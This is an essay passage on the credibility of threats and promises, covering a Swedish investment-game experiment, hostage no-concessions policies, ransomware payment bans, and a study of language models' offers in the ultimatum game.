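Students at the Stockholm School of Economics played in anonymous pairs, with the "seller" and the "buyer" in different rooms. The seller could spend 60 kronor, then about $8, to create 100 kronor. If she did, the buyer proposed how to divide the 100. She could accept or reject his proposal. If she rejected it, he got nothing and she lost her 60. Each pair played once.

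If both players care only about money, the seller shouldn't invest. Once she has spent the 60 kronor, she is better off accepting even one krona than rejecting it, so the buyer has no reason to offer more. An offer of 80 would give each of them a profit of 20, but the buyer would have to make it after he no longer needed her cooperation. Gauthier's farmer is in a similar position once her neighbour has harvested her crops.

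In one version of the experiment, nobody could send messages. In another, the seller sent a message along with her decision to invest, and in a third, the buyer sent one before the seller decided. The students could write whatever they liked.

| | No messages | Seller writes | Buyer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer, in kronor | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
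| Investor's average profit, in kronor | −12.9 | −6.4 | 8.8 |

Messages from sellers clearly increased investment. The increase with messages from buyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. But only the buyers' messages left investors with a profit on average.

Nine of the 21 sellers who invested threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Four buyers met the demand, and five offered less. Only one of the five sellers who received lower offers carried out her threat, rejecting an even split of the 100 kronor. Another had said she would take no less than 80 but accepted 30.

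Ten of the 16 investments in the third version followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten buyers kept their word.

This pattern would be rational by Gauthier's 1994 test. A buyer who keeps a promise of 80 still makes 20 kronor, more than he would have made if the seller hadn't invested. A seller who carries out a failed threat loses her whole investment, when she could have recovered some of it. But the students may have had other reasons for acting as they did. Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by supposing that people dislike both inequality and breaking their word.

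If a seller has threatened to refuse anything below 80 kronor and a buyer offers 50, accepting leaves her 10 down and him 50 up, a gap of 60. Rejecting leaves her 60 down and him with no gain or loss, which is also a gap of 60. She would be giving up 50 kronor without making the result more equal.

Suppose that each krona by which she is behind bothers her as much as losing *α* kronor, and that breaking her word bothers her as much as losing *l* kronor. The largest offer that she can credibly threaten to reject, if it is below 80, is then

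(*l* + 100*α*)/(1 + 2*α*)

Ellingsen and Johannesson estimate *l* at about 24 kronor, though anything from 4 to 44 would be consistent with their data. The more a seller minds being behind, the less her threat adds. If she doesn't care about inequality (*α* = 0), a threat can raise the least she will accept from almost nothing to 24. If *α* is 1, she would reject offers below about 33 even without a threat, and a threat raises this minimum only to 41.

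A dislike of inequality has the opposite effect on promises. Suppose a buyer would offer 33 kronor if he had promised nothing. If he cares only about his own money and keeping his word, he can credibly promise another 24 kronor, or 57 in total. But suppose each krona by which he is ahead also bothers him as much as losing a quarter of a krona. Giving the seller one krona reduces his lead by two, so it feels like losing only half a krona. With the same reluctance to break his word, he can then credibly promise up to 80 kronor.

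Under the model, a seller would reject more than 50 kronor only if breaking her word bothered her much more than estimated, yet one seller rejected 60 and another rejected 75. The researchers wondered whether the second had understood the offer. Nine threats is also a very small sample, and it may matter that the sellers who made them were in the weaker position. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest testing a case more like a kidnapping, in which the stronger side threatens and the weaker side promises.

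They also wondered whether people feel a stronger urge to keep promises than to carry out threats. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, later tested whether people keep promises only to avoid disappointing someone who is relying on them. His results suggest that people also care about keeping their word for its own sake, but don't show whether people feel the same about threats.

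The students couldn't read each other's policies. A buyer able to do so would have ignored the four threats that turned out to be empty. Better prediction might also have helped honest buyers, since sellers didn't invest after seven promises of 70 or 80 kronor. If those buyers would have kept their word, as the others did, each seller missed a profit of 10 or 20 kronor. So in this experiment, being easier to predict would have hurt most of the people whose threats buyers challenged and helped those who made sincere promises.

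### Refusing to pay for hostages

A government can announce, before any kidnapping takes place, that it will never pay for hostages. The United States has had such a policy since 1973, when members of the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. When a journalist asked President Nixon about this, he said the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later, the kidnappers killed two Americans and a Belgian.

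*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) describes how this answer to one question became a general policy. Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation in the 1970s, finds little evidence that the policy has reduced kidnappings. He suggests that kidnappers may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care.

Kidnappers have had reasons to doubt the US policy of refusing concessions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages released in Lebanon, and the kidnappers took more hostages while the sales went on. The US government has also generally let families, companies and other governments pay ransoms for Americans, so a kidnapper could correctly predict that Washington would refuse and still expect to make money.

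Other kidnappers want something they can get even if a government refuses their demands, such as publicity or hostages to protect them from air strikes. Some make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can blame it for the hostages' deaths. One database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of them, and most of these perpetrators seem to have been criminals who wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from the government or a family.

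Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) found more support for refusing concessions in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They used a statistical model in which the rate of kidnappings can shift over time, and compared groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. Brandt and Sandler's *Hostage taking* (2009) had also found that past concessions affected later kidnappings more than anything else in its model.

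But kidnappers don't seem to avoid Americans. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 from Italy, 143 from France and 137 from Britain. Britain, like the United States, refuses to pay, while France and Italy have reportedly paid. The study finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped. A 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton also found little sign that jihadist groups choose their victims by nationality.

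These findings don't directly contradict each other. Kidnappers may take more Americans than Italians because more Americans live and travel within their reach, and they might have taken even more if the US government had paid ransoms. Brandt and colleagues try to estimate how much difference paying makes by following groups of countries over time. But other things also changed over those years, including where the kidnappers operated. According to Jenkins, al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa found Europeans easier to capture than Americans or Britons.

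The policies also differ less in practice than in theory. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in about 11% of cases with American hostages and 10% of those with British ones, compared with only 24% for ten countries with a reputation for paying. The data therefore can't show what would happen if one country always paid and another never did.

### What the hostages pay for deterrence

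Even if refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnappers, it may not prevent enough kidnappings to make up for the harm to people who are kidnapped anyway. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America reports that such groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans.

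As a rough calculation, suppose a country that refuses to pay would have 100 citizens kidnapped, and that paying would lead to 87% more kidnappings, the highest of the estimates. At the rates in the West Point study, kidnappers would kill 47 hostages if the country refused and about 22 if it paid. Refusing would prevent 87 kidnappings, but about 25 more hostages would be killed.

These figures probably exaggerate the harm done by refusing to pay, because jihadist groups had other reasons to kill Americans, whose country was bombing them. The figures also leave out deaths from attacks that the ransoms may finance. If paying for the other 165 hostages finances attacks that kill more than 25 people who were never kidnapped, refusing saves lives overall. Jenkins thinks the risk of financing attacks is a reason to keep the policy of refusing even if it doesn't deter kidnappers.

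The early history of political kidnapping gives clearer evidence that kidnappers respond to the concessions they expect. In 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. The next year, it released 40 for the German ambassador and agreed to release 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina, the government refused to negotiate, so guerrillas began kidnapping company executives. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its own officials, but it also gave kidnappers a reason to target companies.

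Uruguay refused too, and its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. Yet by the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the governments' often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. He also points out that families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping has remained fairly rare there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Someone who expects to go to prison has a reason not to take a hostage even if he is sure the family will pay.

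### Banning ransom payments

A government can try to make kidnappers expect its citizens to refuse by banning ransom payments. Italy and Colombia both did this for a time, with little apparent effect on kidnapping. Jenkins warns that such a ban may only drive negotiations underground, and that few people would want to prosecute a family for saving a relative.

Governments have more recently applied the idea to ransomware, software that criminals use to lock an organisation's computers until it pays. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws that bar state agencies and local governments from paying. In July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Other businesses would have to tell the government before they paid.

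The British plan is meant to make hospitals, schools and power companies less attractive targets. That could work against criminals who choose their victims carefully, though they might turn to private firms, as the Argentine guerrillas did. It would have less effect on those who send the same malicious email to thousands of organisations, since they attack before they know whether the victim is allowed to pay. Some criminals can also make money by selling stolen data. The effect of any such ban is hard to measure because victims can hide both the attack and the payment.

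### Language models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig tested six language models, including GPT-5 mini, two versions of Llama, and models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral. None was among the most capable models available when they published the results. Each model had to divide sums ranging from $10 to $10,000, or state the smallest share it would accept. The researchers told it whether the other player was a human or an AI, and whether it was playing for itself or advising a person. They ran each combination 50 times, starting afresh each time. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% on average and would accept almost anything, in line with backward induction. The small Llama model offered 68%. The larger one averaged 44%, but it offered another AI nearly everything when playing for itself and far less when advising a human. Mistral's model offered 62% and would accept no less than 47%. Several models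 offered less when more money was at stake, and most offered more to humans than to other AIs.

When explaining their offers, the models often mentioned the risk of rejection, and some gave up far more than they needed to avoid it. The larger Llama model would accept about 10% on average, less than a quarter of what it typically offered. But none of the models stood to gain or lose any money, and small changes in the description of the players changed their answers a lot. The smallest share a model says it will accept counts as a policy here, because the model states it before seeing an offer. However, Araujo and Uhlig never showed that figure to a proposer or told the models that the other player might be able to predict their replies. Their results therefore show how these models handled an unfamiliar opponent, but not whether any of them would demand more from an opponent that knew its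 policy.
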